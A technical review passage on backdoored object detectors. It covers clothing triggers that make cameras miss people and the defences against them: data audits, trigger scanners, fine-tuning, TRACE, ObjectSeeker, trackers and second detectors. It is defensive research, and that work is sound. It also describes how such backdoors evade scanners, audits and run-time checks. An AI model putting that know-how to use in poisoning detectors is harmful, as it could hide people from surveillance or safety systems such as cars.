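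In 2026, *BadDet+* measured the gap between pasted and real triggers on four detectors. It trained them on photographs with a pasted blue square, then tested them on other photographs with the pasted square and on the real signs with a Post-it note. The trigger was at fixed positions. The table gives the share of signs that disappeared from the detectors' output, with the pasted trigger first and the real one second.

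| Detector | Deleting boxes | Morphing | Penalty during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.02% / 14.54% | 13.21% / 15.22% | 93.77% / 59.59% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.21% / 0.53% | 12.89% / 7.72% | 94.90% / 61.95% |
| DINO | 94.40% / 70.28% | 64.29% / 54.87% | 97.75% / 85.16% |
| YOLOv5 | 65.05% / 35.50% | 54.37% / 50.65% | 92.95% / 65.56% |

The penalty method lost 34 points on FCOS but only 13 on DINO. The drop therefore depends on the detector as well as the trigger. Two backdoors that look equally strong in a digital test can perform very differently in the physical world.

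Morphing had the smallest gap on every detector except Faster R-CNN, where box deletion had a smaller gap because it almost never worked to begin with. This fits the idea that more realistic training images transfer better. But Morphing hid fewer real signs than the penalty method on all four detectors, so a small gap does not mean the backdoor is strong. The comparison may also be unfair to Morphing, because *BadDet+* adapted it to hide signs of any class.

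Training with triggers at random positions lowered the penalty method's success rate with digitally pasted triggers by 5 to 10 points, though those tests also used random positions, which makes them harder. With real signs, it raised the rate by 1 to 3 points on three detectors and lowered it by 8 points on DINO. Digital results were therefore a poor guide to which kind of training would work better with real triggers.

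The two test sets differ in their signs, cameras and places, so the gap is not only due to swapping a pasted square for a real note. Ordinary misses probably contribute little to it, at least for Faster R-CNN, which missed only 0.5% of the real signs after training with deleted boxes. This low rate suggests the signs were easy to detect, which could have made them harder to hide.

The physical results also cover only one trigger colour, blue. In digital tests on FCOS with random positions, blue squares hid 84% of signs, while squares in other colours hid 93 to 96%, so a note in another colour might have hidden more real signs.

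### What carries over from signs to clothing

The sign tests suggest that, for clothing too, a high success rate with a pasted trigger is weak evidence that a real one will work. They don't show how much the success rate would drop with a real T-shirt.

A sign is flat and rigid and usually faces the traffic, so a sticker on it keeps its shape. A print on a shirt folds, turns with the body and gets covered by arms. A flat pasted picture leaves out these changes, so the gap should be wider for clothing. But a sticker is also much smaller than a shirt print. With the same field of view as in the earlier camera example and a frame 3,840 pixels wide, a standard Post-it note (7.6 cm) would be about 23 pixels wide at 10 m and 4 at 60 m, while a 25 cm print would be about 75 pixels wide at 10 m.

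The two T-shirt studies used different kinds of training examples. Qian and colleagues trained on pasted pictures, and their strengthened backdoor fell from 81% on photographs to an average of 60% on real video. This 21-point loss is within the 13 to 34 points that the penalty method lost on signs, but the detectors, triggers and footage are too different for the agreement to mean much. Ma and colleagues trained on photographs of people wearing the actual shirt, so their backdoor did not have to transfer from a pasted trigger to a real one.

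That difference may explain part of the gap between the two studies' results on video. Researchers could test this directly by poisoning one copy of a dataset with pasted pictures of a shirt and another with the same number of photographs of people wearing it, training a detector on each, and running both detectors on the same videos.

### An experiment that would separate the conditions

To find out how much each condition matters, researchers would need to change one at a time while everything else stays the same. They could use one garment and a fixed reference setting, with two changes to each condition:

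| Condition | Reference | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3 m | 6 m, 12 m |
| Angle | 0° | 30°, 60° |
| Light, measured at the shirt | even daylight | dim light, direct sun |
| Movement | standing | walking, sitting down |

Changing each condition alone takes 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 settings, including the reference. Changing them in pairs adds 24, because there are six pairs of conditions and four combinations for each. The total is 33 settings, compared with 81 for every combination.

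Pairs of conditions matter because two that each lower the success rate a little may lower it a lot together. Suppose the success rate is 98% in the reference setting, 90% at 12 m and 85% in dim light. If the losses add up, the rate in dim light at 12 m should be 98 − 8 − 13 = 77%. A measured rate of 40% would mean that the two conditions together weaken the backdoor by more than the sum of their separate effects.

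As a control, a clean detector of the same design should process the same footage. The volunteers should also repeat each setting in an ordinary shirt. If the backdoored detector misses them in that shirt too, it has become worse at finding people in general. With eight volunteers and ten seconds per setting, the trigger shirt and the ordinary shirt would each need 44 minutes of footage. Reporting results by volunteer as well as by frame would show whether one person's build or way of moving accounts for a result.

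The same footage could then test several versions of the backdoor. One would be trained with poisoned samples from the reference setting only. Others would add the same number of dim, distant or ordinary samples. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

If a backdoor fails at 12 m but works there once its training includes distant samples, it failed because the original training lacked them. If it still fails, the camera probably no longer captures enough of the trigger. The difference matters for defence because an attacker can add training samples but cannot make a detector recognise a print that is out of view.

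A smaller version of the experiment would need no new filming, because Ma and colleagues have released their 552 poisoned images and 19 test videos. Retraining YOLOv3 with only the dim or only the distant images among the 50 would show which of them changed the results on the court and at the car park.

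## Finding a backdoor before a detector is used

Companies usually accept a detector after measuring its accuracy on images the supplier has never had. All four backdoored detectors in the T-shirt study by Ma and colleagues would pass this check. The table compares them with clean detectors of the same design. Of the four, only the Faster R-CNN had altered training.

| Detector | mAP, clean | mAP, backdoored | AP for "person", clean | AP for "person", backdoored |
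|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 86.19 | 86.14 | 89.20 | 88.70 |
| YOLOv4 | 85.15 | 86.29 | 89.75 | 89.86 |
| CenterNet | 76.50 | 76.53 | 81.34 | 82.14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.81 | 79.78 | 83.49 | 84.63 |

The largest drop for "person" is half a point, on YOLOv3. The same detector lost 3.3 points on aeroplanes and gained 2.7 on horses, two classes unrelated to the backdoor. Half a point is therefore well within the ordinary variation between two trained models, and a buyer rarely has a clean version of the detector for comparison.

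A few triggers in the test images would not make a backdoor much easier to find. If 10 of the 5,000 people in a test set wear the trigger shirt and the detector misses all 10, recall falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

### Looking for people without boxes

A company that trains its own detector can check the data first. Missing-box poisoning leaves people without boxes in the images, and software can look for them:

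1. Run a person detector from another source over every training image.
2. Keep only its high-scoring boxes.
3. Flag each box that has an IoU below 0.5 with every annotated person.
4. Have someone look at the flagged people.

The second detector must be trained on different data, because one trained on the same poisoned images could miss the same people. The attacker can't easily evade the comparison, because a network can learn the trigger only if it is reasonably clear in the poisoned images, and a person whose shirt print is clear is usually easy to detect.

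A rough estimate of the workload can start from the 552 poisoned images in the T-shirt study, mixed with 14,041 ordinary ones. If the second detector finds 90% of the unboxed wearers, it flags 497 of them. If honest labeling mistakes and false alarms produce a flag in 5% of the ordinary images, there are 702 more. Someone would have to check about 1,200 flags, and 41% of them would be for people wearing the trigger.

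With only 20 poisoned images, the same assumptions give 18 wearers among 720 flagged people. A reviewer who judged each case separately might dismiss all 18 as annotators' mistakes. Sorting the flagged people by clothing would make the pattern much clearer, because 18 people in the same blue shirt would stand out from the variety of clothes expected among people overlooked through carelessness.

No one seems to have published detection rates for such an audit on data poisoned with a worn trigger.

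An audit for missing boxes can overlook some poisoned images. In *TransCAB*, the wearer appears only after the software shrinks the image, so the audit has to use the shrunken images. Even those don't reveal Align, the attack that places triggers in the background, because every real object keeps its correct box. To find it, an auditor would have to look for a pattern that recurs in unrelated scenes. An audit also can't protect a company that outsources training, since the attacker can add poisoned images after receiving the clean data.

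### Searching a model for its trigger

A buyer who receives a finished model can scan it. The best-known method, trigger inversion, searches for a small pattern that produces the backdoor's effect. The scanner needs the model's weights and a few clean images, but no example of the trigger. It pastes a patch into the images:

altered image = (1 − m) × original image + m × p

The mask m determines where the patch covers the image, and p is the patch's pattern. The scanner repeatedly adjusts both to reduce:

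error relative to the suspected effect + β × total size of the mask

For cloaking, the suspected effect is that the detector classifies the person as background. The second term favours small patches, and β sets how strongly. If a very small patch reliably produces the effect, the model probably has a backdoor.

Searching for a trigger works for image classifiers, which give one answer per image, but detectors give thousands. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Django* why averaging the error over all the boxes near an object can mislead the search. In one backdoored model, 85% of those boxes had a high background score even without the trigger.

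Suppose 100 candidate boxes surround a person. The detector gives 97 of them a background score of 0.99 and the other three a score of 0.1. With the usual error formula, −log(score), the average error is:

(97 × 0.01 + 3 × 2.30) ÷ 100 = 0.08

The search appears to have nearly succeeded, but the detector still finds the person because of the three remaining boxes. Django therefore weights each box separately, using a bell curve that moves during the search. Boxes that are starting to change count most, while those that have already changed or hardly react count less.

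The scanner also has to identify which class the backdoor affects and which class it changes that one to. For COCO models, this would take an average of 6,320 searches. Django first runs clean images through the model and records which wrong classes often appear among the top five for each box, because a backdoor tends to affect these predictions even when the trigger is absent. This cuts the number of searches to about 93.

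Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 models from TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. About half of the models were backdoored. The researchers report an average ROC-AUC of 0.913 for Django. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scanners adapted from image classification averaged about 0.59.

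Largely the same team then built a second scanner, which Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe in *ODSCAN*. It works in three steps:

1. It pastes random patches on or near objects in clean images and selects the five pairs of classes that react most.
2. For each pair, it optimises a patch inside a small square. It starts with all nearby boxes, then concentrates on those that react. A second mask keeps the patch close to a simple polygon, since the search otherwise tends to produce scattered dots.
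3. It flags the model if a patch works on at least 60% of the images and the affected boxes have an average score of at least 0.8 for the new class.

ODSCAN found 95% of the backdoored TrojAI models and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. It found 44 of the 47 models with a disappearance backdoor. It came first in the harder of the two TrojAI rounds on object detection, with a ROC-AUC of 0.926 against 0.763 for the runner-up, and took about seven minutes per model.

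Most flagged models may still be clean if backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 downloadable models have a backdoor. At ODSCAN's rates, scanning them all would flag 95 backdoored models and 582 clean ones, so only 14% of flagged models would have a backdoor. A flag would be a reason to test the model further, for example by printing the recovered patch and filming it.

### Why a garment is a different search problem

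All these rates are for triggers much like the ones the scanners were built to find. Shen and colleagues say their study is limited to static polygon triggers, and Cheng and colleagues assume the trigger is a small patch that does not cover the whole object.

The size assumption matters a great deal. Cheng and colleagues varied the width of ODSCAN's search square on 12 backdoored and 12 clean models:

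| Width of the square, share of image width | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 6% (the default) | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 12% | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 25% | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The triggers in these models were usually 5 to 10% of the image width, so the test shows that the square has to match the trigger's size. ODSCAN might still find a large trigger if the square were large too. But a shirt's size in the image changes with its distance from the camera. With the camera from the section on distance, a shirt front 50 cm wide spans about 20% of the frame at 2 m and 4% at 10 m, so a square of fixed size would fit the shirt only on people at one distance.

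The changing shape of clothing may be less of an obstacle. Ma and colleagues argue that scanners such as Django fail against clothing because real triggers stretch, fold and turn. But a scanner only has to find one flat picture that hides people in ordinary photographs, and a backdoor that tolerates a moving shirt may well respond to a flat picture of it.

Some of ODSCAN's results support this. It recovered working versions of two triggers, a hollow circle and a traffic sign, although the researchers had told it which class to target. It also detected 39 of 40 models whose trigger was two ordinary objects appearing together. But those backdoors changed labels or created false objects, and none involved clothing.

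False alarms could be a bigger problem. Some patches can fool even a clean detector, and ODSCAN assumes that these are less effective than a real trigger. That assumption is doubtful for garment-sized patches on people. The adversarial T-shirt of Xu and colleagues hid its wearer from a clean YOLOv2 in 64% of indoor frames, which is above ODSCAN's 60% threshold, and a patch pasted into a photograph has no folds to weaken it. A scanner that searched for shirt-sized patterns might therefore flag many clean person detectors.

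Cover samples also make the search harder, because a scanner that found only the bear or only the blue cloth would get little indication that it was close to the full trigger.

Ma and colleagues did not run either scanner on their detectors, so nobody knows whether either one would find the shirt. The experiment would be fairly easy because their poisoned images are public. It could also skip guessing classes, because a buyer worried about cloaking needs to search only for a change from "person" to background.

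### Scanning without reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion is still used. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) presents ODSCAN, which relies on it, as its method for object detectors. But newer work has moved partly to checks that run alongside the detector, such as the one in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, and partly to scanners that don't try to rebuild the trigger.

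The latest such scanner is DistScan, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. It measures each class's share of a detector's raw predictions on clean images, before non-maximum suppression removes duplicates, and compares that share with the class's frequency in the training data. Wang and colleagues found that planting a backdoor shifts the raw predictions away from the training frequencies, even when no trigger is in view.

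In tests on COCO and PASCAL VOC with two detector designs, DistScan's average accuracy was 27 percentage points higher than the best applicable earlier method's. A method like this could work for backdoors triggered by clothing because it makes no assumption about the trigger's size or shape.

The tests covered only attacks in which one trigger affects every object in the scene. A backdoor that hides one person in one shirt changes far less of what the detector has learned, so the shift in its raw predictions could be too small to notice. The buyer also needs to know the class frequencies in the training data, and a dishonest supplier could misstate them.

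### Further training on clean images

A buyer might try to erase a backdoor, without looking for it first, by training the model further on clean images. This tends to weaken the backdoor without removing it. Clean images contain no trigger, so the detector makes few errors on them that would force it to change its response to the trigger. That response fades only as a side effect of other changes. The mathematical analysis in *BadDet+* supports this explanation. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper's backdoor changes the network only along features that are absent from clean images.

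Ma and colleagues retrained the backdoored CenterNet on plenty of clean data to add two object classes. They used the VOC images, 300 COCO samples for each of the 20 existing classes, and 158 samples for the two new ones. They trained for 50 rounds with most of the network frozen, then another 50 with none of it frozen.

The average attack success rate afterwards was still 78.54%, down from 98.95%, but it fell to 52.56% in the open-ground video where the wearer turned up to 90 degrees. A wide angle alone does not explain this drop, because the rate stayed higher in a video with turns of up to 60 degrees than in one where the wearer faced the camera throughout.

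The further training reduced the number of videos in which CenterNet never detected the wearer from 12 to 4. For an alarm that goes off at the first detection, this is a larger improvement than the averages show.

*BadDet+* considered a buyer with much less data. The researchers fine-tuned backdoored traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2 or 4% of the clean training set, and repeated each test ten times with different images. They tried ordinary fine-tuning and sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant that favours network weights that still work well after small changes. Before fine-tuning, the backdoor hid 84 to 98% of the signs with the trigger. Afterwards, it still hid more than 40% in most cases.

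These results are weak evidence about what thorough retraining could do, because the attacker who made these backdoors controlled the training and a hundred images is very little. Still, given these results, the T-shirt test and the earlier test by Chan and colleagues, a buyer has little reason to rely on routine fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor

Retraining works better when the images include the trigger. Cheng and colleagues pasted the patches that ODSCAN had recovered into clean images, kept the correct boxes and labels, and fine-tuned the models on these images. This reduced the attack success rate to almost zero for three kinds of backdoor, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning worked against only one of the three. They did not test the repair on disappearance backdoors, but the same logic applies because the detector would be trained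 on examples in which an object with the trigger has a box.

If the trigger is a piece of clothing, a data audit could supply examples for retraining the detector. If the audit found hundreds of images of people in the same shirt with no boxes drawn around them, the company could add the missing boxes and use the attacker's own images to teach the detector to find people wearing that shirt.

Other methods are designed to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) presents one that finds and removes backdoors by looking for inconsistencies between a detector's modules. According to *BadDet+*, the method needs only clean data but works only on two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. It therefore doesn't work on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 or CenterNet, the detectors that learned the T-shirt backdoor most easily.

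Even for Faster R-CNN, the method might have trouble detecting the T-shirt backdoor, though no one seems to have tested this. Ma and colleagues altered the region proposal network and the features that both stages share. If both stages then treat the wearer as background, there may be little inconsistency between them to find.

In January 2026, *BadDet+* reported no known method for removing backdoors from object detectors that works regardless of the detector's design. It did not test pruning, which removes parts of the network that seem unnecessary for clean images, because existing versions are made for image classifiers. *ODPure* attempted removal later that year.

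### Testing with real clothes

A buyer can also test the detector physically before accepting it. Volunteers in many different clothes walk in front of the camera, and the new detector and an independent one process the same footage. If the independent detector finds someone the new one keeps missing, the tester checks what that person is wearing.

The test should favour the attacker as much as possible, because a trigger that works only under good conditions is still a backdoor. Volunteers should therefore stand close to the camera in good light and turn around, since the trigger might be on the back. A strong backdoor would show up within seconds, so ten seconds per garment should be enough, which comes to about 33 minutes of footage for 200 garments.

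The difficulty is choosing the right garments. If a share f of all garments sets off the backdoor, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen garments does so is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one garment in 10,000 triggers the backdoor, a test of 200 garments has a 2% chance of including one. The odds could be better if garments that resemble the trigger also hide the wearer from the detector. If one garment in 500 is similar enough to have a noticeable effect, the chance rises to 33%.

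Whether a tester finds the backdoor depends heavily on which clothes they happen to try. In the T-shirt study, one of the three lookalike blue shirts hid its wearer in 14.5% of frames. A careful tester would probably notice this, because a clean detector should rarely miss someone that often at close range. A tester who tried only the other two blue shirts, or the bear shirt in red, would have found no sign of the backdoor.

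If a detector is tested on 300 randomly chosen ordinary garments and none confuses it, probably fewer than 1% of ordinary garments would. But an attacker chooses a garment deliberately, and one that nobody tested could still fool the detector every time.

Testers can improve their chances by starting with clothes an attacker would have a reason to choose, such as the uniforms and safety vests worn at the site. Hats, bags and umbrellas belong in the test too. To cover thousands of garments, testers could run both detectors on existing photographs of people and group the disagreements by clothing. This would be much cheaper than filming, but the photographs may not include the trigger.

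A physical test is far more powerful when testers already have a suspected trigger, such as a shirt that an audit found on many people without bounding boxes. Filming that shirt can confirm the backdoor and later show whether a repair worked. The test after the repair has to include close range, where the retrained CenterNet still never detected the wearer.

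## Detecting a triggered person while the camera runs

An operator can also look for a backdoor during use, when the attacker has to bring the trigger into view. But at 30 frames a second, a system has only 33 milliseconds for each frame, and the published methods TRACE and ObjectSeeker each run the detector at least 80 extra times to check one image.

### Testing objects against new backgrounds

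*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* presents TRACE, which checks single images for triggers. It needs only the detector's output, not its weights or training data, so it also works with a detector on a supplier's server.

TRACE makes use of detectors' partial reliance on context. A car on a road usually gets a higher score than the same car pasted into the sky. But if a trigger makes the detector report a false object, the score hardly depends on the scene, because the detector has learned to react to the trigger anywhere. TRACE faintly blends 30 unrelated background pictures into the image, one at a time, and measures how much each object's score varies, taking unusually little variation as a sign of a trigger.

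Some harmless objects are stable too. Stop signs, for example, all look alike, and detectors recognise them almost anywhere. TRACE therefore compares each stable object with a reference picture of its class and ignores close matches.

This test can't find a cloaked person, because a person without a box has no score to measure. TRACE has a second test for such cases, which uses a stop sign as a probe:

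1. Paste small pictures of a stop sign at several random places in the image and run the detector.
2. Repeat this 50 times with new places.
3. Record the stop sign's score at each place, and any other object that the detector did not report before.

In a clean image, the stop sign scores highly wherever it is placed. Its score drops sharply near a trigger that makes objects disappear, because the trigger also weakens detection of nearby objects. When the stop sign completely covers the trigger, its score recovers, and the hidden object may reappear.

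The table gives TRACE's ROC-AUC on COCO photographs. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table also includes Detector Cleanse, an earlier check by Chan and colleagues that blends pieces of clean objects into each box the detector outputs.

| Detector | TRACE, pasted trigger hides one class | Detector Cleanse, same attack | TRACE, two natural objects form the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
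| YOLOv5 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| DETR | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

TRACE can detect cloaking even when there is no bounding box to examine, but it does worse when the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella. *Supplementary Material for “Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models”* (2025) attributes this weakness to the same features being both harmless and part of the trigger. The umbrella backdoor in *CIS-BA* reportedly evaded three defences, including Detector Cleanse, but TRACE was not among them.

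The tests used still images, and none of the triggers was a garment. A stop sign small enough to leave a person recognisable may be too small to cover a shirt, in which case the detector would still miss the person. The stop sign's score might also drop less, since the detector could apparently still find people right next to the wearer of the T-shirt trigger.

An attacker who controls the training can try to make the detector evade TRACE. The researchers tested this by adding a penalty that made the detector respond to both tests the same way with and without the trigger. Against the disappearance attack, one setting reduced TRACE's ROC-AUC to 0.58, while the backdoor still succeeded 75% of the time. They treat the drop in the backdoor's success rate as evidence that TRACE is robust. A 75% success rate is poor for getting past an alarm that goes off at the first detection, but it could still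 endanger a person in front of a car.

The two tests together add 80 detector runs per image, so checking every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video would add 2,400 runs a second. Checking one frame a second would still add 80, nearly three times the detector's normal workload. At that rate, each camera would need 86,400 checks a day. The researchers do not report a false alarm rate, but even 1% would produce 864 false alarms a day.

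### Covering the trigger

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, describe a defence against adversarial patches that could also work against triggers. It covers parts of the image and checks whether an object reappears:

1. Divide the image with 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines, evenly spaced.
2. For each line, blank out everything on one side and run the detector on the rest. Then do the same for the other side. This takes 120 runs.
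3. Discard a box from these runs if more than 60% of it lies inside a box from the normal run, because the detector has probably already found that object.
4. Merge similar boxes among those that remain, and add the results to the output.

Suppose a person is 1.7 m tall and wears a print 25 cm tall, centred 1.3 m above the ground. A line just below the print leaves the lower 69% of the person's height in view. If the trigger includes the shirt's blue cloth, the line has to be at the hem. With the hem 80 cm above the ground, 47% remains in view, and the detector has to recognise a person mostly from the legs. In one set-up that Xiang and colleagues tested, a box from a masked image also needed a confidence score of at least 0.8.

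The lines are also too far apart to fit distant people closely. In the earlier camera example, with frames 1,080 pixels high, the lines are about 35 pixels apart and a person 10 m away is 255 pixels tall, so the nearest suitable line could cut off up to 14% more of the person than necessary.

### What the guarantee covers

Unlike TRACE, ObjectSeeker has a mathematical guarantee, which applies to particular objects in annotated test images. For each allowed position of one patch of a given size and shape, a separate procedure looks for a mask that covers the whole patch but still lets the detector find the object well enough. If it finds such a mask for every position, no pattern on the patch can remove the object from ObjectSeeker's output.

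Certified recall is the percentage of all objects that pass this procedure. The table gives it for a square patch that covers 1% of the image.

| Detector and photographs | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| Swin Transformer, VOC | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| YOLOR, COCO | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| Swin Transformer, COCO | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |

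A worn trigger belongs in the last column, where the guarantee is weakest. It is also often larger than the patch in these tests, and certified recall for patches on the object falls as they get larger. In the camera example, a 25 cm square print covers 1.7% of the frame at 2 m, and a shirt front 50 cm wide and 60 cm tall covers 8%.

An object passes only if ObjectSeeker would detect it even with the patch in the worst possible position, so these figures do not mean that it would miss four out of five wearers. The patch is larger than 47% of COCO objects and can cover many of them completely, whereas a print on the chest leaves the head and legs uncovered. Xiang and colleagues did not test how often ObjectSeeker would find the wearer of a trigger shirt.

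The proof does not depend on how the detector was trained, so it should also apply to a backdoored one. But the published certified recall figures are for clean models, so a buyer would have to calculate certified recall for that detector.

The guarantee is also weak because, by default, any box of the right class that overlaps the object at all satisfies it. In a crowd, step 3 could discard a box around the wearer's legs because it lies inside a neighbour's box. The wearer would still count as found, because the neighbour's "person" box overlaps them.

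### Objections to ObjectSeeker

Ma and colleagues consider ObjectSeeker too slow for real-time uses such as self-driving cars. Xiang and colleagues had partly addressed this in the ObjectSeeker paper. Running the method on eight graphics processors made it 6.6 times faster, and with other optimisations it could process 25 images a second. That is a lot of hardware for one car, but a building is an easier case because the system could check only some of the frames, as Xiang and colleagues also suggest. At one frame a second per camera, the same hardware could serve about 25 cameras.

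Ma and colleagues also write that ObjectSeeker becomes ineffective when several people wear the trigger. Its standard guarantee does cover only one patch, but Xiang and colleagues tested an extension that combines masks in pairs against two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. On a sample of 200 VOC images, certified recall was 52% for patches far from the object but only 5% for patches on it. Combining masks also takes a lot of computation, because 40 single masks give about 800 pairs.

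Several trigger shirts may be less of a problem than several adversarial patches. Each shirt hides only its own wearer, so a mask that covers one shirt should let the detector find that person even if another shirt is still in view. ObjectSeeker combines the results from all its masks, so it could find each wearer with a different mask. This is inferred from how the backdoor works, not from tests.

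The last objection is that ObjectSeeker mainly works against digital triggers. Ma and colleagues write that Xiang and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with physical ones, but the discussion of physical attacks in *ObjectSeeker* suggests the opposite. The proof assumes the attacker can choose any pixel values, including ones that no printer or lighting could produce, so Xiang and colleagues call it "over-conservative" for physical attacks. Folds shouldn't matter much either, because a mask works regardless of the trigger's shape. Xiang and colleagues do acknowledge that the guarantee is weak for patches on the object, which is a more serious problem for clothing.

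### Following people through a video

TRACE and ObjectSeeker examine each image separately, but a tracker can keep a person in the record after the detector starts missing them. The two main studies of worn triggers did not use a tracker, but their results give some idea of when one would help.

A person wearing a trigger does not necessarily become easier to detect by coming closer or moving into better light, because the trigger also becomes clearer. In virtual tests by Qian and colleagues, the ordinary backdoor mostly failed at 7 m but worked at 2 m, so a detector is more likely to lose an approaching wearer than to pick them up again.

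The system could alert someone when a track ends in the middle of an open floor, because people normally leave the picture at its edges, through a door or behind an object. A person walking at 1.4 m per second takes 3.6 seconds to get from 7 m to 2 m, but a typical tracker deletes a track after two seconds. The rule needs no extra detector runs, though ordinary missed detections would also set it off.

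A system could also keep tracking the person without the detector by searching each new frame for the pixels inside the last box. The backdoor doesn't directly affect this search.

None of this helps if the detector never finds the person, as happened with YOLOv3 in the counted frames of most T-shirt videos. The detector has the best chance of finding the wearer when their back is to the camera and the print is out of sight. If someone enters that way and then turns around, the tracker can keep their track active for a while. If someone faces the camera first and turns away later, the system can follow the new track backwards through the recording to find when it missed them.

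### A second detector

The best evidence for any run-time defence comes from a clean YOLOv5 that Qian and colleagues used only as a baseline. If it had run alongside the backdoored detector, it would have found the person wearing the trigger in at least 95% of frames in each of their nine real videos, even though the two detectors had the same design.

Checking each frame with a second detector takes one extra run, compared with 80 for TRACE and 120 for ObjectSeeker. The second detector can be smaller and less accurate than the main one, because it only needs to find the person occasionally to reveal that the two disagree.

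As in a data audit, the second detector must not have learned from the same poisoned images. Models from different suppliers could share a backdoor if both suppliers bought the same annotated images or started from the same pretrained weights. A different architecture alone is not enough, because in the T-shirt study one set of poisoned images backdoored all three one-stage detectors.

The operator also has to decide how the system should respond when the detectors disagree. A car could react to anyone either detector finds, but this would cause more false alarms and unnecessary braking. A surveillance system could wait until the disagreement has lasted a second before responding, which would filter out most brief errors.

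With a fixed camera, a simple motion check could help. The software compares each frame with a picture of the empty scene and flags any person-sized moving area that the detector hasn't marked with a "person" box. Shadows, animals and trolleys would cause false alarms, but the comparison uses no training data that an attacker could poison.

### More cameras and other sensors

Adding cameras helps less if they all run the same backdoored detector, because it will fail in every view that shows the trigger clearly. The T-shirt backdoor also worked at wide angles, so two cameras at right angles could both miss the same person. Placing the cameras on opposite sides, as suggested earlier, is safer.

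If two cameras cover the same area, an operator could run a different supplier's detector on each. This would check each detector against an independent model with a second view, without extra detector runs. The system would have to match people's positions between the two views, and the check would work only where the views overlap.

Sensors that do not record visible light offer another check. A printed bear has little effect on LiDAR, which measures distances, and probably little on a thermal camera. But the detectors that process this data are also neural networks, which attackers can poison. Ma and colleagues credit a 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues with the first disappearance attack on a LiDAR detector, and thermal detectors have similar weaknesses, as described earlier. To defeat both sensors, an attacker would need to poison both detectors and bring either one trigger that works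 on both or a separate trigger for each.

How the system combines the sensors also matters. If each sensor has its own detector and the system reports anyone either detector finds, a backdoor in the camera's detector can't cancel the other's detections. A single network trained on both kinds of data might give less protection. If an attacker deletes a person's box from its training data, the network could learn to ignore anyone in the blue shirt, whatever the other sensor measures. Both points are inferred from how such systems work, not from tests with worn triggers.

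For some purposes, a simpler sensor would be enough, such as a light barrier across a doorway or a motion sensor that reacts to body heat. These sensors can't tell a person from a large dog, but they don't learn from data that a supplier could poison.

### Comparing the defences

None of these defences requires knowing what the trigger looks like. They differ mainly in the resources they require and how much evidence supports them.

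| Defence | What it needs | Extra detector runs per checked frame | Evidence with worn triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Public background and reference pictures | 80 | None; tested on still images |
| ObjectSeeker | A detector that recognises partly covered people | 120 | None; tested with simulated patches on still images |
| Tracker | Some detections of the person | 0 | Inferred from detection patterns |
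| Independent detector | A model trained on other data | 1 | Clean baseline found the wearer in 95–99% of frames in nine videos |
| Opposite camera | A view of the side without the trigger | 1 | One video filmed from behind; detector found the wearer in over 99% of frames |
| Second sensor | Its own clean detector | 1, on the other sensor's data | Inferred |

For most operators, an independent detector looks like the best first choice. It is cheap, and it is the only option here that has been tested on several videos of a person wearing a real trigger. TRACE and ObjectSeeker make more sense when no trustworthy second model is available.

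The methods can also work together. When the second detector finds someone whom the main one misses, ObjectSeeker's masks could help explain why. If the main detector finds the person only when a mask covers their shirt, the shirt is probably a trigger or an adversarial pattern. If the two detectors disagreed in one frame out of 1,000, checking only those frames in a 30-frame-per-second video would add an average of 3.6 detector runs a second, instead of the 3,600 needed to check every frame.
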